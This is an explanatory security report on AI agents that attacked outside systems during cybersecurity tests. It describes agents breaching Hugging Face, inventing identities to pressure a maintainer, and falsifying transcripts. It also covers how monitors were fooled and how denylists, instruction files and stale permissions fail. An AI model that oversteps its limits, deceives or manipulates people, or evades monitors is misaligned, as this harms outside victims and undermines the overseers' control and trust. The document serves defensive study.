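AISI deliberately left internet access open so its agents could download tools. It ran them in virtual machines isolated from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, in 43 runs. The other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs.

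AISI had also made an error in the prompt for some runs, which gave the agent the impression that the challenge couldn't be solved within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each tested whether the missing safeguards would have helped. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its original level with the agent program and instructions that OpenAI ships with Codex. Anthropic reports that the cyber classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it has studied in depth, and that the approval classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them. The last figure matters most to the team because it relies on that kind of classifier. However, the developers ran these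 tests themselves, on incidents whose outcome they already knew.

### How the incidents came to light

OpenAI had several earlier signs that something was wrong. Around 26 May, an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a test in which agents were using the mirror to communicate and to reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The mirror broke down under the agents' traffic on 4 July, and even after the investigation that followed, the people in charge of incident response did not understand the importance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

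Hugging Face cut off the attackers on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach. Three days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the intrusion to the police. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agent it was. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected.

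An alert on 19 July about an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure finally led the company to the answer. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies compared their findings.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had found three incidents by the next day. The two victims it managed to contact had noticed nothing. The review missed a group of transcripts from tests with internet access, and Anthropic discovered the fourth incident only in August, while collecting material for METR.

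AISI's general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. By then, the agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days.

The team should therefore add to its list, for each connection, which record would show misuse and who reads that record. Misuse of the mirror would appear in the mirror's own log, since the container's proxy would show only ordinary connections to a permitted address. The team should also decide beforehand which alerts stop the agent automatically. OpenAI's staff had to decide during an investigation whether to stop the test, and they let it continue.

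### What the organisations changed

OpenAI removed the mirror from its research environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, so that a program that gets through one still faces the other. It is also extending its use of monitors that read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It believes that its current monitors would have issued an alert more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

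Monitors of this kind call for some caution, because comparable ones missed the Mythos 5 case when Anthropic tried them on its own incidents. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated the claim as true. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action while the agent is running, reliably caught the behaviour. Anthropic has also set security requirements for outside companies that test its unreleased models without safeguards, and has added a test that can be solved only by going outside the permitted systems.

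AISI no longer grants internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, and staff who want it must justify it. It is introducing network controls that allow only particular kinds of access, which it already used in its other tests. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that every task has a legitimate solution. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement soon enough.

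### What the investigations leave uncertain

It is well established that the attack on Hugging Face happened and roughly how large it was. Hugging Face detected it independently, and OpenAI found some of the stolen credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Wijk and colleagues reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and estimate that they have a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July.

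The investigators' account of why the agents acted as they did is less certain. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught these agents making errors and excusing bad behaviour, and they can't rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. The attacking agents had also falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts, though the investigators found only small and obvious examples. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators state that, except where they say so, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

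The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the remedies that OpenAI planned, so the public has only OpenAI's account of them. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the cause. OpenAI has found that one of the training runs behind its research model rewarded agents for probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and that such probing became more common as training went on. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for a single cause of the model's faulty reasoning and didn't find one.

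Anthropic's later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further incidents of similar severity. But Claude closely reviewed only the roughly 2% of transcripts with visible signs of internet access, so the search would have missed an incident without such signs. METR is due to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks, and AISI also plans an outside review. Irregular has promised a white paper, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*.

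None of this shows how often a coding agent would do something similar in ordinary work, and AISI says it can't yet estimate that. The team's agent has no instructions to attack anything, which should make such behaviour much less likely, but it will sometimes face a task it can't complete with the tools it has. The first agent OpenAI describes attacking the mirror, in May, was trying to fill in a spreadsheet whose source files it couldn't download.

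### Escapes or configuration errors?

Anthropic argued in July that its incidents differed from OpenAI's because its models had used a connection that was already open, whereas OpenAI's had exploited a new flaw to get out. It considered its cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the program and environment around the model). AISI likewise says that its agents did not escape, and Scientific American reported the case the same way.

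McKerchar of Sophos, a company that sells defences against intrusions, extends the argument to OpenAI. He regards the attack on Hugging Face as more a failure of containment than a story about a new kind of attacker, and thinks the outcome still depends on long-established security practice. His view has considerable merit, since a login shared by many workloads, an internal service with its own route to the internet and an alert that nobody follows up are all old problems. Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned.

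A configuration error explains how an agent reached a real system, but not why the agent attacked it. OpenAI's agents had instructions from ExploitGym to use one specified weakness. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after noting in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

Anthropic has since withdrawn part of its defence. It had relied on what the models wrote about being in a simulation, and it now thinks they interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. To test this, it restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the transcript and made it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also built a simulated copy of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in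 roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. All three had the same configuration, so the difference must come from the models. But because the copy was a simulation, the percentages may not apply to real systems.

In July, Hugging Face went to the police before anyone had connected the attack with OpenAI. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off powerful models, a possibility that the law firm Pinsent Masons notes some commentators wondered about.

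Much of the disagreement comes from using "escape" to mean both breaking through a control and acting beyond what anybody authorised. OpenAI's agents did both. Anthropic's and AISI's agents did not have to break out of their test environments to reach the internet, so "escape" is the wrong word for their cases, but they still acted against people who had never agreed to take part. The team's draft would count either as a failure if private code reached an outsider. Its incident log should have separate fields for the control that failed, if any, and for what the agent did without permission, because a stricter network rule may fix the first without changing the second.

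## Checking whether written permission rules block what they are meant to block

A network rule limits where a running program can connect. The team also has rules about which actions may start. The security department wants to know whether each of these rules stops what its writer meant it to stop.

### Lists and instruction files

An allowlist names the actions that may run without further checks, and a denylist names those that may not run. For shell commands, the entries are usually patterns that the agent program compares with the command's text. Developers also write rules in instruction files, which the model reads as part of its input. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and several other agents read AGENTS.md. For example, a developer might write that the agent must never put customers' secrets in logs.

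The agent program, rather than the model, applies an allowlist or a denylist. If a command matches a deny rule, the program blocks it regardless of the model's reasons for running it. No program enforces an instruction file this way, so the file only affects what the model is likely to attempt. According to Anthropic's documentation on permissions, instructions in CLAUDE.md "don't change what Claude Code allows".

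| Written rule | What applies it | What happens to an action that the rule omits |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | The agent program | A person or a classifier decides, or the program refuses |
| Denylist | The agent program | The action passes on to the remaining rules and checks |
| Instruction file | The model | The model decides |

A list can still fail because the text of a command doesn't reliably show what the command will do. Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form of a command that the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Similarly, the University of Vermont notes that Claude Code can reach a file through its built-in file tools or through the shell, and that a control on one route does not automatically cover the other. Claude Code applies its file rules to shell commands that it recognises as reading or writing files, but not to programs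 that open files on their own. The operating system's sandbox covers those programs too.

### A test of 1,709 denylists

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, measured how often denylists have gaps of this kind. They collected 1,709 lists from public projects on GitHub: 1,000 for Claude Code, 573 for OpenCode (an open-source agent) and 136 for Codex. They asked whether, when a list stops one command from doing something to a file, another command on the same machine can do it without being blocked.

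They considered seven operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying a file, and changing its permissions or its owner. By their definition, a list blocks an operation if it stops at least one command that performs it. The list blocks the operation incompletely if the machine also has a command that performs it and matches no rule. For each operation, they calculated

rate = lists that block the operation incompletely ÷ lists that block it at all

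Lists that ignore an operation altogether don't count, because their authors may not have wanted to block it.

To find alternatives, Chen and Lin gave a language model the documentation of each command on a standard Linux system and asked which of the operations the command could perform. A program then ran every proposal in a sandbox and checked the result. To test whether a command could read a file, the program created one containing a random marker and accepted the proposal only if the marker appeared in the output. It sent failed proposals back to the model with the error message, for up to five rounds. This method could miss an alternative, but it would not normally accept a wrong one. The whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25.

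Of the denylists that try to block a given operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% were incomplete, depending on the operation. The range is the spread across seven operations, not a confidence interval. Chen and Lin's abstract leaves out the condition that the lists try to block the operation, and calls 69.0–98.6% of the denylists fragile. Rashidi writes that the figure depends on the class of bypass, but it depends on the operation the list is supposed to block.

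The rates were high for all three agents and at every level of project popularity. However, only 11 of the lists came from projects with at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), so the study provides little evidence about well-known projects.

Denylists that only partly blocked reading a file needed 217 more commands on average to block it completely, and even the best of them needed 200. Those for deletion needed 54 more on average, while those for changing a file's permissions needed only three. A denylist may therefore be practical for a few narrow operations, particularly in a container with few programs installed, but it is a poor way to keep an agent from reading a file.

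Chen and Lin found statistical support for two reasons the lists have gaps. One is that people writing the lists forget lesser-known commands. Rarer commands, as measured by Debian's statistics on how many people install each program, were more likely to get past a list, although popularity made almost no difference for deletion. The other is that people leave out multi-purpose commands because they need them for ordinary work. Commands that could perform more than one of the operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one.

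Both explanations are plausible, but the tests did not measure what the people who wrote the lists knew or intended. A command that performs several operations has more chances to get past a list, so it would score higher even if every omission were an oversight. Chen and Lin rejected a third explanation, that list writers miss commands that appear to serve some other purpose, because commands whose short help pages mention an operation were bypasses more often than those whose pages do not (40.1% against 5.7%). That comparison is also weak evidence, since a command documented as performing an operation is more likely to be able to perform it.

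The repair depends on the cause. The team can add a forgotten command to its list as soon as somebody notices it, but blocking a command that developers use all day would stop their work.

A 90% rate for incomplete lists would not mean that 90% of dangerous actions succeed. The study assumes an attacker who knows the list and controls which command the agent proposes. It does not measure how often an agent would use an alternative in ordinary work, or what damage would follow. It also tests the list alone, whereas in the team's arrangement a command that no deny rule matches may still go to the approval classifier, and the container limits whatever runs.

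In other respects the rates are too low. Chen and Lin describe them as a lower bound because the model can't generate every alternative. They also left out network operations, so the rates don't cover the team's main worry about its repository token, which is that something might send it out.

### Testing an instruction file at a boundary

Many teams rely on an instruction file when a list seems too crude. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, November 2026) tested one such file, 278 words long, on four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Each agent worked through small programming projects with no file, with the rules file, or with a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri registered the hypotheses and analysis code in advance, and turned off the vendors' permission prompts to measure the effect of the file alone.

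Three of the agents also faced four kinds of temptation: a service that refused a request when a forbidden alternative was available, a destructive shortcut, an instruction planted in the project's content, and a recommendation to install an invented package. For the first three temptations, Dhuri planned to compare the file with a gate, a filter that uses no model and that blocks and logs forbidden requests.

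With the gate in place, agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 runs, three without the file and two with it. All five were OpenCode runs, and the gate blocked every attempt. With the neutral file and no gate, the same kinds of request reached the simulated service in 7 of 45 runs.

We can't tell from these numbers whether the rules file works. In those three tests, a script error put every run without a file and every run with the rules file behind the gate, so we don't know what these agents would have done without it. Each combination of temptation and file also had only 15 runs, and Dhuri had decided beforehand not to give a verdict on fewer than 20. Even when none of 15 runs crosses a boundary, the 95% interval for the true crossing rate extends to about 20%.

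The rules file may have changed OpenCode's behaviour. Without a file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project in all five runs. With the rules file, the token never reached the service in five runs, although the agent once tried to send a credential it had found and the gate stopped it. Five runs are too few to establish an effect, but other work suggests that such files can strongly influence agents. Dhuri cites a study by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an out-of-date instruction file in about 90% of their choices. An agent that usually follows a file may be useful, but the team can't report the file as a boundary.

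The rules file also lowered Codex's score on hidden tests of the finished code from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Two of the file's rules were to do exactly what each task specified and to require a special key for any operation that a caller might repeat. Codex applied the second rule to functions whose task descriptions didn't mention a key. Dhuri, who wrote both the file and the tests, acknowledges that this reading was defensible, so the lower score shows that agents can read the same sentence differently, not that Codex disobeyed.

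The gate's perfect record needs a similar qualification because, as Dhuri notes, a gate stops only the requests on its list. Dhuri had built the forbidden routes and could list them all, which the people who wrote Chen and Lin's denylists could not do for a whole operating system.

### Turning instructions into enforceable rules

A team could try to move its security instructions from CLAUDE.md into permission rules. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, checked how often Claude Code has a control that could enforce such instructions. Yan extracted 4,661 candidate passages from 481 public CLAUDE.md files, and a language model classified 870 of them as security rules. The model compared those rules with Claude Code's documented controls, and two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180 passages.

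About 4–16% of the security rules had a matching control, depending on how close the match had to be. The strictest standard required a control to cover the same action, target, condition and approver without also blocking many safe actions. Under that standard, the estimate was 4.4%, with a 95% interval from 2.6% to 6.7%. A ban on one specific command can meet it, but a ban on committing secrets can't, because the built-in controls don't inspect the contents of commits.

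Some of the remaining rules can still be enforced, since Yan did not count controls that need extra code, such as a scanner for secrets. Dhuri cites ContextCov, which turns instruction files into checks outside the model. It reached 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. Yan's sample came from a search capped at 1,000 results, and the extraction method found about two thirds of the eligible rules.

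Developers get no indication of which instructions in the file a control enforces, which is why Yan calls the file a write-only channel. The team should mark each security instruction with the control that enforces it, or with "none" if there isn't one.

### Allow rules that permit almost anything

Allowlists typically err by allowing too much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. Anthropic considers allowing an interpreter practically equivalent to allowing any shell command.

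Anthropic does not make clear what the two smaller percentages are shares of. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits almost anything. If they are shares of the rule writers, about half did. The figures come from Anthropic's own data, in an announcement that promotes automatic approval as the better option, and they don't show how many of these users ran the agent inside a container. One broad rule ends a whole series of interruptions, which may explain why users write them.

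Automatic approval mode suspends allow rules for interpreters and other programs that can run arbitrary code, but only while the mode is on and only if Claude Code recognises the rules. Chen and Lin found a gap in the list Claude Code uses to recognise them and reported it to Anthropic. The team should check its own allow rules for such programs, whichever mode it uses.

### Choosing between an allowlist and a denylist

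If an allowlist omits something the agent needs, the agent has to ask or do without, so somebody notices and can add the entry. A gap in a denylist causes no inconvenience, so it can remain until an agent or an attacker uses it. An allowlist needs new entries as the team takes on new work, while a denylist has to account for every program on the machine, including those added by updates.

Allowlists are therefore the safer default, but they reduce an agent's usefulness more. A coding agent uses a wide variety of commands, and each one missing from the list causes a delay. To avoid these delays, users may add entries so broad that they amount to general permission. Some users prefer not to decide in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that lay users in an experiment chose "ask" for 114 of 140 standing rules. Allowlists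 also need pruning, because a permission can remain on the list after the reason for granting it no longer applies.

A short allowlist of specific routine commands makes sense for the team, with the classifier deciding the rest. A few deny rules are still useful against actions an agent might take out of habit, and they take little effort to write. If a restriction must hold against an attacker, the team should enforce it through the container, the egress proxy or the token's permissions.

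The team can test its deny rules much as Chen and Lin did. For each rule, it writes down the effect the rule should prevent, then tries several ways of producing that effect in a copy of the container that holds harmless data. The team should report whether the rule, the classifier or the operating system stopped each attempt. If only the classifier stopped an attempt, the deny rule contributed nothing to that result.

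### Policies with mistakes in them

This kind of test requires someone who knows what the rules should achieve. Rashidi's survey of 39 papers found that every enforcement mechanism it covers assumes that the policy is correct and its author is trustworthy. None of the papers proposing these mechanisms examines what happens when a policy is too broad, contradicts itself, or grants more than its author intended because a narrower rule would have taken longer to write.

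Formal methods don't remove this assumption. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that 11 of the permission systems it reviews express their policies with some degree of formality, but that none verifies the code that enforces them. Verifying that code would be valuable, but it would prove only that the code follows the policy, including any mistakes in the policy, such as allowing an interpreter.

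Rashidi thinks that mistakes in policies are plausibly at least as large a source of risk as failures of enforcement. Rashidi also says that the literature does not yet measure these mistakes, which is a little too strong, because Chen and Lin measure one kind. They assume that the agent program applies every rule flawlessly, so the gaps they found are mistakes in the lists, even though Rashidi files their study under enforcement. However, they infer the list writers' intentions from what the lists block, and they acknowledge that finding out the actual intentions would require interviews.

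Some mistakes come from misunderstanding the syntax. Claude Code accepts path rules for certain file tools but never matches them. A path that begins with a single slash starts from a folder that depends on where the settings file is, so a rule meant to protect a project's secrets can end up protecting a different folder. Claude Code warns about some errors, such as a deny rule that names an unknown tool, but a valid rule can still fail to do what its author wanted.

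The team can catch many errors in its permission rules by having a second person describe what each rule does before its author explains it. Where the two descriptions differ, the team should test the rule and correct it.

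## Finding permissions that outlive the check that granted them

A permission rule can match its author's intention exactly and still let the wrong thing through, because what it covers has changed since somebody approved it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, in which a program checks that something is safe and then relies on that check after the thing has changed. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) points out that this can happen between an AI agent's tool calls, because the model has to interpret one result before it makes the next call, while other programs keep running.

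### How an approval goes out of date

A permission can outlive its check when the checked file changes. Suppose the developers in the example review the repository's test script on Monday, find it harmless and write an allow rule for running it. On Tuesday the agent edits the script, as it is allowed to, while fixing a bug, and on Wednesday it runs the script. The command's text hasn't changed, so the rule still matches, but nobody has approved what the script now does. This can happen without an attacker. The same problem can arise when a program outside the container trusts a settings file that the agent has rewritten since a developer approved it.

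A browser agent looks at a page, picks a button and clicks it. If the page changes before the click, the click can do something else. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies this case, in which the gap between looking and clicking falls within a single step of the agent's work.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a common interface through which AI applications find and use outside tools. A program called an MCP server offers the tools, and the agent program passes a description of each one to the model, which decides what to call. A developer may read the descriptions before approving the server. If the server later sends a different description, the old approval still applies and the model reads the new text. The new text may just be clearer, or it may contain hidden instructions to the model, an attack known as tool poisoning.

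The code behind a tool can change while its name and description stay the same. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) explains that users install MCP servers by name from a public registry, and that the server's code runs with the user's credentials and file access. Whoever later controls the name inherits the trust that the user gave to the original server.

A **credential** can stay unchanged and valid after the reason for granting it ends. For example, a developer might give the agent a token to publish one release. The token still works after the release is out, and an attacker could use it through a prompt injection a week later. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses its title phrase for permissions of this kind. The repository token in the team's container is one of them because it stays valid whether or not the current task involves a push.

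### The evidence from TOCTOU-Bench

Lilienthal and Hong built a benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, from an existing set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. They removed the prompt-injection tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They found a possible flaw in 56 of these, where one call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes it hasn't changed. The benchmark counts tasks where this flaw is possible, but doesn't measure how often anything changes between the two calls or how much harm follows.

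They tried three remedies, with GPT-4o as the main model:

- Rewriting the user's request, so that the agent avoids relying on old information, reduced the number of flawed plans from 55 to 53.
- An automatic monitor looked for risky pairs of tool calls. It caught 25% of the flawed sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, but only 14% of those in the agent's own plans.
- Fusing two tools into a single operation cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the Slack tasks.

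With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a flaw fell from 12% to 8%. If each task ran once, that is a drop from about eight runs to five, a difference too small to establish much.

The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the hand labels, which mark 55 of the 66 plans as flawed. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain the difference. Perhaps the 12% includes only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is about eight, or 12% of the 66 plans. If so, both figures left out most of the flawed runs, and the true improvement could be larger or smaller.

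None of the tasks involves writing software. In the team's case, days may pass between approving a script and running it, and a fused tool can't close a gap that long.

### MCP servers that change after installation

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers and reports general security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them and tool poisoning in 5.5%. These figures describe the servers at one moment, so they suggest how often a user would have been wrong to trust a server in the first place, but not how often a sound approval went out of date.

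Other surveys found much less poisoning. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) detected suspicious tool metadata in 6, 2, 9 and 1 servers across four registries, each with thousands of entries. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers in the official registry and found no tool poisoning. But Kraishan's scanner looks for known text patterns and would miss disguised instructions. It also recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories, so it had no descriptions to examine for many servers.

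Differences between scanners probably explain part of the disagreement. When Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's other findings by hand, only 56% were real, and only 17% were real for one class of flaw. A team that quotes a prevalence figure for MCP flaws should therefore name the survey and its detection method.

Kraishan is more informative about change. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. Kraishan classes the changes in 40.6% of the servers as silent because the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. For 370 servers (4.2%), the address moved to a different host under the same registered name, and MCP has no way to notify users who had already installed the server.

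"Silent" changes are often less serious than the term suggests. Any rewording of a server's general description in the registry counts as one, and 36.4% of the servers had at least one such rewording. Kraishan also thinks most of the 370 moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the agent program can distinguish a migration from a takeover. The registry also doesn't store tool definitions, so these figures wouldn't include changes in what a tool does.

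Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security finding (odds ratio 2.96, 95% interval 2.56 to 3.42). Kraishan suggests that silent changes and security findings both result from a less mature development process, which is plausible, but the data show only a correlation. The number of stars a server's repository had was almost unrelated to the number of findings, so popularity is a poor guide to safety.

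### Permissions that end with the subtask

Santos-Grueiro's system, PORTICO, withdraws an agent's extra permissions when the work that justified them is complete. The permissions end on particular events rather than after a set time, so Rashidi's description of PORTICO as issuing time-limited tokens is inaccurate.

Before the task starts, somebody writes a contract that lists what the agent may use from the outset, what else it may request, which events end those extra permissions, and what is always forbidden. In one example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it through to a second. It starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it asks for the second file, PORTICO checks the contract and issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file, that kind of action and that part of the task. After the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws the handle and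 refuses any further use of it. The model can't extend a permission by claiming it is still working, because PORTICO accepts only trusted events, such as the result of a test that PORTICO itself started.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that grants the same permissions at the same moments but never withdraws them. Both completed the task in all 10 runs. When the agent tried to reuse a permission afterwards, PORTICO blocked it all 10 times and the other version allowed it all 10 times. That result follows almost directly from the design, so it confirms that withdrawal works but doesn't show that agents often attempt such reuse. In six further cases, a live model received a planted instruction to reuse an old permission. The version without withdrawal carried out the forbidden action every time, and PORTICO never did.

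Withdrawing permissions can leave work unfinished. Santos-Grueiro ran 37 coding tasks five times each, many of which needed access beyond the initial permissions. Agents completed 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO and 180 of 185 under a fixed allowlist, although they stayed within the task's scope in every PORTICO run and in only 92% of the allowlist runs. Some of the gap in completion comes from PORTICO's narrower initial permissions. A smaller comparison on real software projects comes closer to isolating the effect of withdrawal. Agents succeeded in 31 of 42 cases with it and in all 42 without it. The failures occurred when a contract ended a permission too early, provided no trusted way to renew it, or relied on a model that didn't request it again.

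Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write. If a contract grants too much, PORTICO will also allow too much, as with any faulty policy. If the model has already read a file, withdrawing access doesn't remove the contents from its context, so the team would have to change any password the file contained.

### Flaws in released products

Commercial products have failed to enforce user approval. Rashidi checked several patched vulnerabilities against the US National Vulnerability Database. One was the code-injection flaw that Anthropic fixed in Claude Code 1.0.111. Another was a data-exfiltration flaw in how Claude Code loaded projects. It let a malicious repository obtain secrets, including Anthropic API keys, before the user confirmed that the repository was trustworthy. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.65. A third was a command-injection flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual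 Studio 2022, which was fixed in version 17.14.12.

The code-injection flaw only partly fits the TOCTOU pattern, though Rashidi considers it exactly that kind of race. In both Claude Code flaws, the product acted before the user had answered, so there was no approval to go out of date, and rechecking an old one would not have helped. The product has to leave a project's code and settings alone until the user answers. The Copilot flaw's class alone doesn't show whether timing played any part.

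The coding-agent category at Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026 provides broader evidence that such products can fail in ordinary use. The daily results by Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, list 11 attempts:

| Target | Succeeded with new flaws | Succeeded with a flaw already known | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cursor | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Desktop | 0 | 4 | 0 |

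Contestants prepare their attacks in advance and enter the ones they expect to work, so ten successes in 11 attempts is not a failure rate for coding agents. The table also does not show that Claude Code is safer than Codex. An attack that uses a known flaw still works on that day's version of the product.

In Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), the contest's organiser blames the powerful developer tools underneath the agents and users' misplaced trust when an agent asks them to accept risks they may not be able to judge. The rules reflect the second concern, since they excluded misleading displays only if these were unrelated to permission prompts (Childs, *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*, 2026).

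Trend Micro was still withholding the details of the flaws when it published this account, so outsiders can't tell how many of the entries exploited an outdated approval. Childs classifies one of the Codex entries as CWE-150, failure to neutralise special sequences in input. The organiser scheduled the category again for 6–9 October 2026 (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*).

### Rechecking, expiry and task-bound permissions

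The remedies suit different cases, and nobody seems to have compared them on the same tasks.

| Remedy | Where it fits | Main cost | Gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck just before use | Files, web pages, tool descriptions, plug-ins | A new review after every change, including harmless ones | Kraishan recommends it for MCP servers but did not test it |
| Expiry after a fixed time | Credentials | Interrupted work if the time is too short, leftover access if it is too long | Neither Santos-Grueiro nor Lilienthal and Hong tested a timer |
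| Binding to one task | Credentials, temporary access to files | Contracts to write, and some unfinished tasks | Santos-Grueiro did not test browser tools, databases or online services |

When somebody approves a file, the agent program can store a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If the digest differs when the file is used, the program asks for approval again. The program should make this comparison itself rather than rely on the model, since Lilienthal and Hong rewrote requests to tell the model to confirm the current state before acting, and this hardly changed its plans. The file can still change in the short time between the comparison and the action. The team can prevent this for the test script by keeping the approved copy where the agent can't write and running only that copy.

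Kraishan recommends similar pinning for MCP servers, in which the agent program records the package's digest and the server's host at first use and alerts the user if either changes. Pinning a package also keeps out security fixes until somebody approves the new version. If the server runs on somebody else's machine, checking the host's name can't detect changes to the code there. The median gap between changed versions was one day, and users who get alerts that often may stop reading them.

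The team could tie the repository token to a task and also make it expire. A service outside the container would issue a token when a task needs to push, and ask the repository host to cancel it when the task ends. The host has to do the cancelling because copies of the token would otherwise keep working. A time limit of a few hours would cover tasks that crash or never report that they are finished.

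The team can test this in a copy of its container. For each standing approval, it writes down what somebody checked, changes that thing, and has the agent use the approval again. It might edit the approved script, alter a tool's description on a test server, install a new version of a plug-in, or finish a task and then try the task's token. As with the deny rules, the test report should name the safeguard, if any, that stopped each action.

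## Measuring approval by people and by classifiers

A person or a classifier that approves actions will sometimes be wrong. If the team reports that approval contains the agent, the security department needs to know how often the approver lets a dangerous action through.

### How the three kinds of approval work

In per-action approval, a person decides on each action as it comes up. Standing "allow" and "never" rules settle whole kinds of action in advance, but an "ask" rule only postpones the decision until the action comes up.

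Claude Code combines its approval classifier with deny rules and ask rules. According to Anthropic's current documentation page *Permission modes*, deny rules block actions in every mode, and explicit ask rules still prompt the user when the classifier is on. Since version 2.1.283, terminal sessions on every plan have started in automatic approval mode unless a setting overrides this. The same page warns that this mode "does not guarantee safety".

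The classifier, which Anthropic described in March 2026, works in two stages. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no review. For most other actions, the first stage, which is instructed to block if in doubt, gives a one-word answer. If it flags the action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons about it before deciding. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person to decide.

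The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that an approver blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone had a false-positive rate of 8.5%, and adding the second stage reduced it to 0.4%. But the second stage also let through some actions that the first had rightly flagged, which raised the false-negative rate on real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted this increase to reduce interruptions substantially.

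### The study with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison between people and its classifier when it announced that automatic approval would become the default. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

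The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. That leaves 110 commands that got past both. Having a tester check the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943, so a human check added very little in this study.

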